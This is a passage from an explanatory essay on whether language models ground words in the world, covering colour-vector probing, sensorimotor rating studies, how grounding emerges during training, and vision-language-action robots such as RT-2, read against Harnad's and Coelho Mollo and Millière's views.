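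Other studies examined models' internal vectors instead of asking the models questions. Abdou and colleagues (2021) found that text-only models arrange colour words in a way that partly matches how people perceive the colours, with a better match for warm colours than for cool ones. Li, Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard (2023) compared 12 language models trained only on text with 14 networks trained only on images. A fixed set of weighted sums could translate one kind of vector into the other with some success, and the match improved as the networks got larger. Merullo and colleagues found that a language model could often write accurate captions when a similar translation gave it a vision network's vectors.

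All this is good evidence of relational grounding, and it shows that text contains far more of the structure of the visible world than Harnad's dictionary example suggests. It doesn't establish referential grounding. If colours formed a perfect ring of evenly spaced hues, we could move every colour name one place round the ring without changing how similar any two names are. The real arrangement of colours is less regular, which rules out many such changes, but a good match between two structures doesn't make one of them about the other.

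The experimenters usually had to supply some pairs, such as colour names with their codes or pictures with captions. They could then work out the rest, like a cryptologist who already knows a few words of a message. A text-only model may therefore need only a little help to connect its words with what a camera records, even if it can't do so without any.

### Ratings of smell and movement

Text seems to carry less information about some kinds of experience than others. In a 2025 article in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Qihui Xu and colleagues compared people's and language models' ratings of about 4,400 words. For one set of human ratings, 829 people rated qualities such as how pleasant a thing is or how easy it is to imagine. For the other, 3,500 people rated how strongly they experience a thing through each sense and through actions with different parts of the body, such as the hand or foot.

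The models' ratings were most like people's for qualities unrelated to the senses or movement, less so for sensory qualities, and least so for qualities related to movement. Models also trained on images came closer to people on the visual ratings.

This result concerns sensorimotor grounding, and a supporter of Harnad or Barsalou would expect the improvement from images. But the ratings measure what a system can report about experience. Someone who has never smelled a durian could rate its smell correctly after reading about it, and a more capable text-only model might close some of the gap in the same way. The models in the study were from the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generation, so the size of the gap has probably changed.

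### How a link forms during training

Shuyu Wu and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch to study how words become connected to surroundings. Their paper, *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, uses transcripts of adults talking with children, which include notes about what is happening, such as someone picking up a book. The researchers gave each word two unrelated tokens, one for when it appears in a note and one for when someone says it, so the model at first treated "book" in a note and "book" in speech as no more alike than "book" and "shoe".

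They measured the *surprisal* of the spoken word, which is −log *p*. If the model had learned the connection, the spoken word "book" should have a lower surprisal after a note about a book than after a note about something else, and this difference appeared as training went on. Some attention heads, mainly in the middle layers, gathered information from the notes and passed it to the position where the model predicts the next word. The same mechanism appeared in a different modern type of network and in conversations about images, but not in an older type of network that reads text in order without attention.

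The experiment shows in detail how a network can learn to use a record of its surroundings when it chooses a word. In the main version, though, the record is also text, and a person had already identified the object in the child's hand as a book. The model has therefore connected words with other words, which Coelho Mollo and Millière call relational grounding. The version with images comes closer to sensorimotor grounding, because the model has to find the object in the picture.

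### Models with cameras and arms

Many current models learn from images and video as well as text. Coelho Mollo and Millière don't think this is enough for reference, because a model could learn which patterns of pixels go with which captions without representing anything beyond those patterns. Adding a robot body doesn't automatically help. If a language model turns "bring me the cup" into a list of simple commands and a separate program carries them out, the model's states are the same as they would be without the robot.

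In *vision-language-action models*, one network learns from pictures, words and movements together. An early example, Google DeepMind's RT-2 from 2023, represents each movement of a robot's arm as a short series of text tokens, so the same network can answer a question in words or produce a movement. The tokens stand for quantities such as how far the hand should move, each rounded to one of 256 values. RT-2 learned from pictures and text from the web and from recordings of people operating a robot. In unfamiliar situations it succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 32% for an earlier model without the web training.

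RT-2 could pick out a toy dinosaur when told to pick up the extinct animal, although no recorded demonstration had taught it the word "extinct". This resembles Harnad's zebra example, but a single network did both of the jobs that Harnad had divided between a neural network and a symbol system.

Coelho Mollo and Millière consider newer models of this kind, such as Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π series, among the most interesting cases. They suggest that training keeps some of these models' internal states because those states help the robot choose actions that have the intended effect on the world.

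How far this is true depends on the training. A model that imitates recorded demonstrations is penalized when its movement differs from the person's, even if the movement would have worked. Training then selects states for copying people, just as human feedback selects states for pleasing them. A model that also learns from its own attempts has a better standard, because whether it grasps a cup doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. In late 2025, Physical Intelligence described a π model that improved in this way at jobs such as making espresso and folding laundry. People still decided which results counted as success, but whether the robot achieved them depended on what physically happened to the cups and clothes.

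Harnad doesn't think such machines have solved the problem. In his 2023 post he said a language model that was also an independent robot would "have a shot at it" if its abilities came close to a person's. In a later post, *GPT on Gubelmann on Harnad on Symbol Grounding*, he dismissed anything short of the full robotic test as a fragment, like playing chess.

That is a reasonable standard for explaining the human mind, but it is stricter than his own account of direct grounding. By that account, a robot that reliably finds and picks up apples it has never seen has partly grounded the word "apple". Researchers could test how many other words it can connect with things in the same way, and whether the words it has learned from text then help it recognize things it has never encountered.
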